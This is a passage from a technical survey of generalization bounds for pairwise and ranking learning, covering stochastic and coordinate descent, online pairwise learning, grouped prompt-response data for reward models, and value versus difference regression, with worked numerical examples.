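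$$\frac{\sqrt T}{n}\log n\,\log\frac1\delta+\frac{\log n\,\log^{3/2}(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the iterates stay bounded, the training loss comes within order $\log T/\sqrt T$ of its minimum. Taking $T$ of order $n$ balances this optimization error against the generalization error and gives an excess risk of order $\log n/\sqrt n$. Limiting the number of steps regularizes the model, as the penalty $\lambda$ does in kernel ranking, because stopping early limits how far any one item can move the model.

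Once the draws are fixed, stability depends on the item that the algorithm drew most often. With 10,000 items and 10,000 steps, each item takes part in two steps on average, but the most frequent one usually takes part in 9 or 10. In general, this adds a term of order $\eta\log n$ to the stability bound, which shrinks with more data only if the step size $\eta$ is also reduced. The older theorem of Agarwal and Niyogi would give a gap bound with terms of order $\sqrt{T/n}$ and $\sqrt{n/T}$, which cannot both be small, so it gives no useful guarantee for any number of steps $T$. The newer theorem avoids this problem, but its constants are as large here as for kernel ranking.

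### Coordinate descent

Coordinate descent uses all the pairs at each step but changes only one parameter. *Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning* gives an expected excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ for convex, smooth losses after about $d\sqrt n$ updates, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If the best model's risk is of order $1/n$, about $dn$ updates give an excess risk of order $1/n$. For a strongly convex objective, about $d\log n$ updates are enough for a rate of $\sqrt{\log n}/n$, up to factors that depend on $d$ and the curvature, whereas stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $n$ steps.

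These update counts are a misleading measure of computation, because each update uses the derivative of the average loss over all pairs. With 10,000 items and 10 parameters, $d\sqrt n$ is 1,000 updates, and each one involves 50 million pairs unless the loss allows a shortcut such as sorting the scores. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate with about 10,000 pairs in total. The paper's experiments on AUC maximization measured the distance between the parameters of models trained on datasets that differ in one item. The distances agreed with the theory's prediction that coordinate descent is the more stable method, and they were much smaller for the logistic loss than for the hinge loss.

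### Items that arrive in a stream

In online learning, items arrive one at a time and the learner updates its model after each. For ordinary losses, the next item is new to the current model, so the model's loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the model's population risk. The differences between these losses and the risks form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given the past, and the Hoeffding-Azuma inequality bounds their average. A pairwise loss, however, needs a second item, and if that item comes from the past, the model has already trained on it.

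Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, gave the first generalization bound for this setting. Let $M_t$ be the average loss of the current model $s_{t-1}$ on the pairs that item $t$ forms with all earlier items. They split the difference between its population risk and $M_t$ into

$$\big[R(s_{t-1})-\mathbb E_tM_t\big]+\big[\mathbb E_tM_t-M_t\big],$$

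where $\mathbb E_t$ averages over the new item only. The second bracket is a martingale difference. The first compares the model's performance on old partners with its performance on fresh ones, and they bound it for all models in the class at once. For losses in $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, the probability that the average risk of the models exceeds the average of the $M_t$ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

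$$\Big[2\,\mathcal N\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{16}\Big)+1\Big]\,n\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(cn-1)\epsilon^2}{64}\Big).$$

Here the covering number $\mathcal N(r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the class, and the averages leave out the first $cn$ models. For linear scores with 10 features, score differences within $[-1,1]$, a million items and $c=0.1$, the margin is about 0.21 at 95% confidence. The bound gets worse for richer classes because their covering numbers are larger, and the uniform bounds for training on all pairs at once also get worse for richer classes.

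Pairing each new item with every earlier one also takes more computation as the stream goes on. A common remedy is a buffer that holds only $s$ earlier items. The bound of Wang and colleagues requires the buffer to grow logarithmically with the stream's length $n$. A later bound by Kar and co-workers is of order $1/\sqrt s+1/\sqrt n$, so with 100 items in the buffer its first term is 0.1 however long the stream is. They left open whether a buffer of fixed size could have a guarantee that keeps improving as the stream grows.

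Yang and colleagues answered this with a buffer of one, pairing each item with the one just before it. The current model $w_{t-1}$ depends on item $t-1$, but the model one step earlier, $w_{t-2}$, does not. The two models differ by at most $\eta L$, so evaluating the loss at $w_{t-2}$ changes it by at most $\eta L^2$, and the pair is fresh data for $w_{t-2}$. For convex losses, the expected excess risk after $T$ steps is at most

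$$\frac{\|w^\circ\|^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{3\eta L^2}{2}.$$

For independent pairs, the factor of 3 would be 1. With $T\approx n$ and the best step size, the bound is $\sqrt3\,L\|w^\circ\|/\sqrt n$, or 0.035 in the Bradley-Terry example with 10,000 items. This is smaller than the 0.060 for random pairs because each item is new when it arrives, so there is no generalization gap to add.

The comparison with the simplest alternative is less favourable. A learner that pairs items 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on takes $n/2$ steps on independent pairs, and the standard analysis gives a bound of $\sqrt2\,L\|w^\circ\|/\sqrt n$, or 0.028. As with regrouping, the theory shows no benefit from reusing items.

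Experimental results are mixed on how much it helps to keep more past examples. Wang and colleagues cite results in which training on disjoint pairs did worse than algorithms that keep some history. Yang and colleagues found that training on consecutive pairs did about as well as using larger buffers. On a diabetes dataset, their method reached a test AUC of 0.831, and four alternatives, two of which keep buffers of 100 or more earlier examples, reached 0.825 to 0.830. The standard deviations were about 0.03. The buffered methods took longer to converge.

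All these results assume that the items in the stream are independent. Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour (2021), in *Three Rates of Convergence or Separation via U-Statistics in a Dependent Framework*, extend the approach of Wang and colleagues to items from a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the previous one. An example is a sequence of web pages that a program visits by following random links. They require the chain to be uniformly ergodic, which means that it forgets its starting point at a fixed exponential rate wherever it starts. The main tool is a tail bound for degenerate U-statistics, the part of the average that comes from pair effects. With probability at least $1-b\,e^{-u}\log n$, this part is at most

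$$\kappa\,\|h\|_\infty\log n\Big(\frac un+\frac{u^2}{n^2}\Big),$$

where $\|h\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the pair function, and $b$ and $\kappa$ depend on the chain. Pair effects therefore still fade at nearly the rate $1/n$ that they have for independent items. A chain that forgets slowly can have a very large $\kappa$, and the theorem does not give its value.

### Sampling that adapts during training

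Many training procedures change how they sample pairs during training, for example by drawing pairs with large losses or gradients more often. The draws then depend on the training data, which the arguments above for stochastic gradient descent do not allow. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, handle this with a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior and posterior are distributions over sequences of drawn pairs instead of scoring functions. The prior $P$ draws uniformly from all pairs, and the posterior $Q$ is the sampling rule the learner uses.

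One needs to check stability only for uniform sampling. For convex, smooth losses in $[0,M]$ with bounded gradients, the expected gap under every $Q$ is then at most a constant times

$$\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\max\Big\{\eta\Big(\frac Tn+1+\sqrt{\frac Tn}\Big)\log^2n,\ \frac{M}{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

With $T$ of order $n$ and $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, Zhou and colleagues interpret this bound as a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, which treats the divergence as a constant. However, $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over whole sequences of $T$ draws, so the divergence adds up over the steps. Suppose a sampler draws half of the pairs three times as often as the other half. Each step then contributes 0.13 to the divergence, and 10,000 steps contribute about 1,300. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ gives a bound of at least 13 for losses in $[0,1]$, before including the unspecified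 constant. To keep the total divergence at 10, the sampler could draw one half of the pairs only about 9% more often than the other. The theorem therefore covers any adaptive rule in principle, but gives a useful guarantee only for rules that stay very close to uniform.

The bound also holds without correcting for unequal sampling probabilities, because it concerns only the gap between training and population risk. But without the correction, the algorithm minimizes a reweighted training loss, and the ordinary training loss may stay high, as it did for the hard-pair method in the experiments of Davy and colleagues.

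## Many comparisons under the same prompt

Most of the bounds so far assume a single pool of independent items, any two of which can form a comparison. In grouped data, the $K$ responses to each of the $m$ prompts are independent only given the prompt. A reward model that handles a prompt badly tends to misorder many pairs of responses to it, including pairs that share no response.

### Variation between prompts and within them

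Fix a reward model with a symmetric pairwise loss. Let $\theta(q)$ be its expected loss on two random responses to prompt $q$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $\theta(q)$ over prompts. Given the prompt, the responses are independent items, so the variance formula for all pairs applies within each prompt. Now let $\zeta_2$ be the variance of the loss on one comparison given its prompt, and $\zeta_1$ the covariance of two comparisons that share a response, again given the prompt, with both averaged over prompts. Prompts are independent, so

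$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac1m\cdot\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\Big(2(K-2)\,\zeta_1+\zeta_2\Big).$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more responses per prompt reduce only the within-prompt term. For example, let a loss have total variance $\tau^2+\zeta_2=0.055+0.195=0.25$, with $\zeta_1=0.025$. The last column of the table gives the number of independent comparisons that would be as precise as all the comparisons under one prompt.

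| Responses per prompt | Comparisons per prompt | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance | Effective comparisons per prompt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 4.0 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.055 | 0 | 4.5 |

Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt multiplies the number of comparisons by 20 but the effective number by only 1.7. The effective number cannot exceed $0.25/0.055\approx4.5$ per prompt, however many responses there are.

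### New prompts or new responses

The dependency graph for grouped data depends on whether we treat the prompts as random or as fixed.

If the prompts are random, the graph consists of $m$ separate groups, one per prompt, with an edge between any two comparisons in the same group. An independent set contains at most one comparison from each group, so the fractional chromatic number $\chi$ is $K(K-1)/2$, and the effective number of comparisons in the bound is $N/\chi=m$.

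If the prompts are fixed, two comparisons are dependent only when they share a response. Each prompt's dependency graph is then the same as for all pairs of $K$ independent items, and the effective number in the bound is $m\lfloor K/2\rfloor$. Zhang and Amini note that one plus the largest number of neighbours of any vertex can replace $\chi$ when $\chi$ is hard to compute. With fixed prompts and four responses per prompt, this replaces $\chi = 3$ with 5 and lowers the effective number from $2m$ to $1.2m$.

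The effective sample size for estimating how well the reward model will do on new prompts is $m$. The count $m\lfloor K/2\rfloor$ applies only to new responses to the training prompts, provided they come from the same source as the training responses. For 2,000 prompts with four responses each, the one-sided 95% margins for a fixed model are 0.027 for new prompts and 0.019 for new responses.

The smaller margin applies only to the prompts in the sample, not to new prompts. Suppose the model misorders every comparison under half of all prompts and none under the other half. With 2,000 prompts and 16 responses each, the fixed-prompt margin is 0.0097. But the share of sampled prompts that the model gets wrong has a standard deviation of 0.011, so the training average understates the population risk by more than the margin in about 19% of samples, rather than 5%.

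A bound for new prompts can be better than $m$ suggests if we know that no prompt is much harder than another. Let $\theta(q)$ lie in an interval of width $w$ for every prompt. We can apply Hoeffding's argument to the responses with the prompts fixed, and then again to the $m$ values $\theta(q_i)$. The exponents add up, and the effective number in the bound becomes

$$\frac{m}{w^2+1/\lfloor K/2\rfloor}.$$

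With four responses and misordering rates that range from 0.1 to 0.4 across prompts, this is $1.7m$. When $w$ is close to 1, the plain count $m$ is better. In practice we rarely know $w$, since a reward model may fail completely on some rare kind of prompt.

### A budget of 12,000 comparisons

Suppose that a laboratory can pay for 12,000 comparisons. It could use 12,000 prompts with one comparison each, or 2,000 prompts with four responses and six comparisons each. If two comparisons under the same prompt have an average correlation of $\rho$ in their losses, the 2,000 prompts are as precise as

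$$\frac{12{,}000}{1+5\rho}$$

independent comparisons. At $\rho=0.3$ this is 4,800. The variances in the table above give exactly this correlation. With four responses, 12 of the 15 couples of comparisons share a response and have a correlation of 0.32, and the other three have a correlation of 0.22. At $\rho=0.1$ the 2,000 prompts would be worth 8,000 comparisons, and at $\rho=1$ only 2,000.

The next table keeps the same variances and spreads the 12,000 comparisons over fewer and fewer prompts. The margin is the one-sided 95% margin for a fixed model on new prompts.

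| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Responses in total | Effective number in precision | Effective number in the bound | Margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,800 | 2,000 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 800 | 4,800 | 2,460 | 800 | 0.043 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 400 | 100 | 0.122 |

If the budget fixes the number of comparisons, it is therefore best to spread them over as many prompts as possible. This can change if most of the budget goes to generating and reading responses. The 24,000 responses in the first row could instead be four responses to each of 6,000 prompts. That gives 36,000 comparisons, which are equivalent to 14,400 independent ones at $\rho=0.3$, compared with 12,000 for two responses per prompt. The two designs break even at $\rho=0.4$. Above that, two responses per prompt are better even when only responses cost money.

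### Replacing a whole prompt

The stability argument carries over once the replaced unit is a prompt together with all its responses and labels. Let $\beta$ now be the uniform stability under such replacements, and let the loss lie between 0 and $M$. Training and test risks weight every prompt equally. The replaced prompt has a weight of $1/m$ in the training loss, so McDiarmid's inequality applies with changes of $2\beta+M/m$. The expected gap is at most $\beta$, because one replacement is enough to turn a training prompt into a fresh one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

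$$R(\hat s)\le\hat R(\hat s)+\beta+(2m\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For kernel ranking with a loss of slope at most 1, feature vectors of length at most $\kappa$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, a replacement changes a share $1/m$ of the training objective. The argument from the section on stability then gives

$$\beta\le\frac{4\kappa^2}{\lambda m}.$$

With $\lambda=\kappa=M=1$, the bound adds about 0.25 to the training loss for 2,000 prompts and 0.10 for 12,000. These amounts do not depend on the number of responses or comparisons per prompt.

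This result comes from work on web search, where the replaced unit is a query with all its documents. *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2008) defines stability by deleting a whole query and proves the same inequality, with $\beta$ equal to twice the paper's stability coefficient. The paper treats the document pairs under a query as independent draws. Pairs from one list of documents are dependent, but the proof only needs the queries to be independent.

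The theorem can be used to compare two versions of the support vector machine for ranking. Ranking SVM averages the hinge loss over all pairs in the training set, so a query with many documents has more influence than one with few. IRSVM averages first within each query and then over queries. With $m$ queries, the stability coefficient of IRSVM is $4\kappa^2/(\lambda m)$. Ranking SVM's coefficient is this value times the ratio of the largest number of pairs under any query to the average number.

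If nothing limits that ratio, it can be as large as $m$, and Lan and colleagues obtain a bound for Ranking SVM that grows with the number of queries. Their bound covers the worst case over all possible lists, but reward-modelling data usually have a limit on the number of responses per prompt. If half the prompts had 4 responses and half had 9, the two ends of the InstructGPT range, they would give 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and the ratio would be $36/21\approx1.7$.

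They trained Ranking SVM and IRSVM on 200 search-engine queries, deleted one query, retrained, and recorded the largest change in the loss on any test pair. Over 30 deletions, this change averaged 1.23 for Ranking SVM and 0.12 for IRSVM. IRSVM also had a slightly higher mean average precision on the test queries, 0.41 against 0.39. The results support weighting queries equally. However, the penalty was tuned on validation queries, and a difference in penalties between the methods could explain part of the difference in stability.

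The experiment does not support the bound as a numerical guarantee. The largest change for IRSVM was 0.27, so its stability coefficient is at least 0.27 at 200 queries. With this value, the theorem gives a bound of more than 19 on the hinge loss, while a constant score has a hinge loss of 1.

### Whether longer lists make the bound worse

Stability concerns one learned model. For a whole class of scoring functions, researchers disagreed at first about how the number of responses per prompt should affect the bound. *Two-Layer Generalization Analysis for Ranking Using Rademacher Average* (Chen, Liu and Ma, 2010) treats queries as independent samples, and documents as independent samples given each query. It splits the generalization error into a part for each layer of sampling and bounds the parts with a two-layer version of Rademacher complexity. The aim was to show how performance changes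 when the numbers of queries and documents change together, which earlier analyses could not do.

A bound by Chapelle and Wu, also from 2010, got worse with longer lists. For linear scores with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, its main term is

$$3G_2\sqrt{\frac Km},$$

where $G_2$ limits how fast a query's loss changes with the Euclidean length of the change in its $K$ scores. *Generalization error bounds for learning to rank* removes the factor $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, by measuring the change in scores differently. Let $G_\infty$ limit how fast the loss changes with the largest change in any single score. For convex losses, online gradient descent that takes one query at a time has an expected excess risk of at most

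$$G_\infty\sqrt{\frac2m}.$$

The improvement depends on the loss. For ListNet, which turns a list's scores into probabilities and compares them with probabilities from the labels, both constants are at most 2. With lists of 100 to 1,000 documents, common in search benchmarks, removing $\sqrt K$ reduces the bound by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. For a Ranking SVM loss that sums over the pairs in a list, $G_\infty$ grows like $K^2$. Averaging over the pairs instead gives $G_\infty=2$ for every $K$, because if every score changes by at most $\epsilon$, each hinge or Bradley-Terry loss changes by at most $2\epsilon$, and so does their average. The bound is then 0.063 for 2,000 prompts and 0.026 for 12,000.

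The paper also explains why the richness of the class should not grow with $K$. A general linear map from a list's $K$ feature vectors to its $K$ scores has $K^2d$ coefficients, where $d$ is the number of features. Reordering the documents should reorder the scores in the same way, and the linear maps that do this form a family with only $2d$ coefficients. Half of those add the same amount to every score in the list, so they don't affect the ranking.

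Longer lists therefore do no harm in these bounds, but they do not help either.

### Regressing on rewards or on reward differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove bounds that show what additional responses contribute. They study data in which each response already has a numerical reward, such as a human rating or a verifier's score, and ask whether a learner should fit the rewards themselves or the differences between them. Prompts are independent, and responses are independent given their prompt. The observed reward of response $a_{ij}$ to prompt $q_i$ is

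$$r_{ij}=f^*(q_i,a_{ij})+b^*(q_i)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent across responses and has variance at most $\sigma^2$. The function $f^*$ belongs to the class that the learner searches. The offset $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt alone. It could arise, for example, if a verifier gives lower scores to every answer to a difficult question. The offset has no effect on which response is better, and adding one leaves every Bradley-Terry preference probability unchanged.

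Value regression minimizes the average of $(f(q_i,a_{ij})-r_{ij})^2$ over all responses. Value difference regression minimizes the average, over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, of

$$\big[\big(f(q_i,a_{ij})-f(q_i,a_{ik})\big)-(r_{ij}-r_{ik})\big]^2.$$

The offset cancels in every difference. Despite the number of pairs, this loss is cheap to compute. If $e_j$ is the error of $f$ on response $j$ and $\bar e$ is the average error under the prompt, then

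$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2=K\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2.$$

For errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6, both sides equal 56. The identity also shows that the $K(K-1)/2$ differences contain only $K-1$ separate pieces of information about the rewards.

Lee and colleagues measure success by the centred squared error, which compares the learned and true functions after subtracting each one's average over the responses to a prompt. It equals half the expected squared error in the predicted difference between two random responses. If the training data cover the responses that matter, a small centred error also limits the regret, which is the expected reward lost by choosing responses with the learned function instead of the true one.

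Their Theorem 3.1 covers a finite class $\mathcal F$ of functions with values in $[-F,F]$ and rewards in $[-R_{\max},R_{\max}]$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest mean squared difference between any function in the class and the expected reward including the offset. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of value regression is at most

$$2\varepsilon+\Big(\frac{22F^2+4FR_{\max}}{m}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{mK}\Big)\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}\delta,$$

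and the error of difference regression is at most

$$\frac83\Big(\frac{7F^2}{m}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR_{\max}}{mK}\Big)\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}\delta.$$

The proof treats each prompt with all its responses as one independent block and applies Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound that uses the variance, to the $m$ blocks. Averaging within a block divides the variance of the noise by $K$. As with the faster rates discussed earlier, the noise that matters shrinks as a function gets closer to the best one. For value regression, the excess risk $r$ must satisfy

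$$r\le4\sqrt{v\,(r+2\varepsilon)}+\frac{8F(F+R_{\max})}{3m}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}\delta,\qquad v=\Big(\frac{F^2}m+\frac{\sigma^2}{mK}\Big)\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}\delta.$$

The square root is at most $(r+2\varepsilon)/3+12v$, and solving for $r$ gives $\varepsilon$ plus the terms in the theorem. The other $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best function.

To see the size of these terms, suppose $F=1$ and the offset and the noise are each $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal chance. Then $R_{\max}=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. If no function in the class fits the rewards better than $f^*$, then $\varepsilon=0.25$. For a million functions and 95% confidence, the bounds are as follows.

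| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Value regression | Difference regression |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 12,000 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.064 |

The bound for value regression never falls below 0.5. The bound for difference regression has no such floor, but it has a term of order $1/m$, so for 2,000 prompts it stays above 0.16 however many responses we add. Without the offset, the two bounds for 2,000 prompts with four responses would be almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.25.

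Some dependence on $1/m$ is unavoidable for general classes. Suppose one type of prompt occurs with probability $1/m$, and the class contains a function that agrees with $f^*$ except on that type, where it reverses the order of the responses. The probability that none of the $m$ training prompts is of that type is about 37%. In that case, the two functions fit the data equally well, however many responses each prompt has.

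The floor for value regression also reflects a real failure of the method, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the class has two functions and each prompt has one good and one bad response. The function $f^*$ assigns these responses 1 and 0, and the other function assigns them 2 and 3. If the offset is 2, the expected rewards are 3 and 2. The squared error is then 4 for $f^*$ and 1 for the other function, so with enough data value regression always selects the function that picks the bad response. Difference regression selects $f^*$, because the true difference is 1 and the predicted differences are 1 for $f^*$ and $-1$ for the other function. Theorem 3.2 of the paper proves that value regression can fail in this way for every number of responses per prompt, in a case where difference regression finds the best policy with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in $m$.

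### Linear reward models

The picture changes for functions that are linear in $d$ known features. Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of value regression, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}d}{m}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm z}d}{m^2}+\frac{(\varepsilon_{\mathrm a}+\sigma^2)\,d}{mK}+\frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_0^2d}{(mK)^2},$$

and Theorem 4.2 bounds the error of difference regression by

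$$\frac{\sigma^2d_{\mathrm C}}{mK}+\frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_{\mathrm C}^2d_{\mathrm C}}{(mK)^2}.$$

The quantities $\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}$, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm a}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm z}$ describe how the misfit from the offset interacts with the features between prompts, within prompts and in the worst case, respectively. All three are zero when there is no misfit. The number of feature directions that vary among responses to the same prompt is $d_{\mathrm C}\le d$. The constant $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme a single response's features can be relative to what is typical, and $\alpha_{\mathrm C}$ measures the same for the difference between two responses' features.

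| Source of error | Value regression | Difference regression |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Offset, finite class | does not shrink | none |
| Size of the functions, finite class | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| Reward scale, finite class | $1/m$ | $1/(mK)$ |
| Noise, finite class | $1/(mK)$ | $1/(mK)$ |
| Offset, linear class | a constant, plus terms in $1/m$, $1/m^2$ and $1/(mK)$ | none |
| Noise, linear class | $1/(mK)$ | $1/(mK)$ |
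| Reward scale, linear class | $1/(mK)^2$ | $1/(mK)^2$ |

The bound for difference regression with linear functions therefore has no leading term in $1/m$. Once there are enough prompts, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduces the bound as much as doubling the number of prompts.

A model with one feature shows why. Let $\tilde x_{ij}$ be the feature of a response minus its average under the prompt. The estimated coefficient differs from the true one by

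$$\hat w-w^*=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde x_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde x_{ij}^2},$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is the noise. The only error is noise, which is independent across responses even under the same prompt. The sum in the denominator grows like $m(K-1)$, so the centred squared error is about $\sigma^2/(m(K-1))$, or $d_{\mathrm C}$ times that with $d_{\mathrm C}$ features. The same coefficient applies to every prompt, so what the learner finds out from one prompt carries over to all others.

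For the budget of 12,000 comparisons, $m(K-1)$ is 12,000 with one comparison per prompt and 6,000 with six. With 100 features and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the leading error is 0.0021 with one comparison per prompt and 0.0042 with six, but the second design needs only a third as many responses.

This count assumes that each response has one noisy reward. If judges compare responses directly and every judgement has its own independent noise, each comparison adds information about the coefficients of a correct Bradley-Terry model, even if it shares a prompt with others. Six such judgements on each of 2,000 prompts would then give about as much information as one on each of 12,000. A single ranking of four responses does not provide six independent judgements, because the judge's opinion of each response affects three of the six comparisons. Lee and colleagues leave the theory for the Bradley-Terry loss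 to future work.

The condition on the number of prompts can be hard to meet. Suppose that one feature is nonzero for only 1% of prompts, such as those that ask for computer code. With 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance that the feature is zero for all of them, however many responses each prompt has. If the feature is $+1$ or $-1$ at random for the responses to the other 1% of prompts, the condition in Theorem 4.1 requires about 7,300 prompts at 95% confidence. About 500 would make it almost certain that the feature appears, but the proof needs an accurate estimate of how often it occurs. Theorem 4.2 has a similar condition on the feature differences. If the features instead vary in the same way under every prompt, the number of prompts need only grow with $\ln(d/\delta)$, as long as there are enough responses in total.

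The result also relies on reward differences being exactly linear in the features. If they are not, the best linear fit differs from one set of prompts to another, and an error of order $1/m$ would return, as it does for value regression through $\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}d/m$. The paper leaves checking this assumption in language-model applications to future work. Even when the assumption holds, measurements of the learned model's risk on new prompts are still subject to the between-prompt variance $\tau^2/m$.

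### When absolute rewards are worth keeping

Differences remove the bias from the offset, but they also discard information. For example, if a feature of the responses to a single prompt equals 2 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, the difference between two random responses is nearly always zero, so $\alpha_{\mathrm C}=7.1$, while $\alpha_0=2.0$. The ordering reverses for a feature that depends only on the prompt and is nonzero 1% of the time. This feature raises $\alpha_0$ to 7.1 but cancels from differences, leaving $\alpha_{\mathrm C}$ at 1.4, so neither method has the better bound in all cases.

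A synthetic experiment varies the two effects separately. It uses 200 prompts with eight sampled responses each. The responses fall into two groups with different true rewards, and 2% of them come from the less common group. Without an offset, value regression has 0.004 lower regret on average than difference regression, because it can compare the groups using reward levels from different prompts. Difference regression has 0.019 lower regret with an offset of typical size 0.5, and 0.25 lower with a typical size of 2. If the less common group never appears in the data, difference regression cannot compare the groups, and its regret is higher than value regression's by 0.84 without an offset and by 0.57 with the largest one.

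A mixture of the two losses did nearly as well as the better method throughout, as long as both groups appeared. The mixing weight minimized the difference loss on held-out prompts in cross-validation, with all responses to a prompt kept in the same fold.

The paper's test on language-model data uses 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets of chat, mathematics, code and summarization tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models supply the rewards. A linear scorer takes 3,072 features from Llama's hidden states. For each of five random seeds, the scorer was trained on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 labelled responses each, and tested on the other 200. It picks one of the 1,000 responses to each test prompt, and the regret is how far that response's reward falls below the highest reward among them.

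With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Beyond 32 responses, it trained on only a random sample of 16 pairs per response, which is 6% of all pairs at 512 responses.

The results are consistent with the theory's prediction that the bias of value regression remains when only the number of responses grows. The experiment does not isolate the mechanism, so it does not establish that prompt-only offsets cause the difference between the methods. The setting also differs from that of the theorems. An existing reward model gives a response the same score every time, so there is essentially no label noise, and the difference between the methods must come from how well linear functions fit the scores. With two responses per prompt, the 800 reward differences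 cannot determine 3,072 coefficients without a penalty, which the theorems do not include.

In a further experiment, the learned scores guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 problems after training on preferences and 15 after training on numerical values. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. The search was run only once per method, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

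## What published guarantees for reward models assume

Lee and colleagues analyse data with numerical rewards, but most reward models learn from judges' choices between two responses. Published guarantees for models trained on such choices bound different quantities, such as the error on the training pairs, the loss on new comparisons, or the regret of choosing responses with the learned reward. Most assume that the training set consists of $N$ independent triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Their confidence terms therefore depend on the number of comparisons, even when the comparisons come from far fewer prompts.

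### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in $d$ known features, such as the outputs of a language model with its last layer removed. Judges rank $K$ responses to each of $m$ prompts according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A judge picks each response as the best with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on.

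Suppose the learner splits each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model, as InstructGPT's developers did. Write $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta^*$ for the learned and true reward differences. Theorem 4.2 then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\text{average of }(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2\text{ over the training pairs}}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}.$$

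The sample size in the bound is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs, so dependence between pairs from the same ranking does not invalidate it. The analysis also treats the prompts and responses as fixed and only the judges' choices as random, so independent judgements under the same prompt each count as a full observation. This is the fixed-prompt setting of the previous section, so the guarantee covers only the pairs in the training set.

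The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. For rewards in $[-1,1]$, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91. For rewards in $[-5,5]$, it is about 490 million, because judges almost always agree on the pairs with the largest reward differences, and it is hard to infer the exact size of a difference from such choices.

A small error on the training pairs does not guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest fitted reward has expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above 1. Rarely compared responses cause this kind of failure. Suppose judges compare A with B and B with C thousands of times, but D with C only once. If D wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows, and more comparisons among A, B and C do not correct the mistake.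 A pessimistic version of the method, which lowers the estimated reward where data are scarce, has regret of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the same problem, where $N$ is the sample size. In general, its regret also depends on how well the training pairs cover the features of the best responses to new prompts.

### Deep networks and clear preferences

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the linearity assumption. The true reward only has to be a smooth function of $d$ inputs with $k$ bounded derivatives. The paper also assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, which suits a recommendation system better than a language model.

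The margin condition limits how often preferences are close. For each prompt, the gap is the probability that a judge prefers the best response to another one, minus 1/2. The share of prompts with a gap of at most $t$ must be at most $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. If the probability is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1 across prompts, the share is $2t$ and $\alpha=1/2$. Values of $\alpha$ near 1 mean that almost no preferences are close, and $\alpha=0$ imposes no condition.

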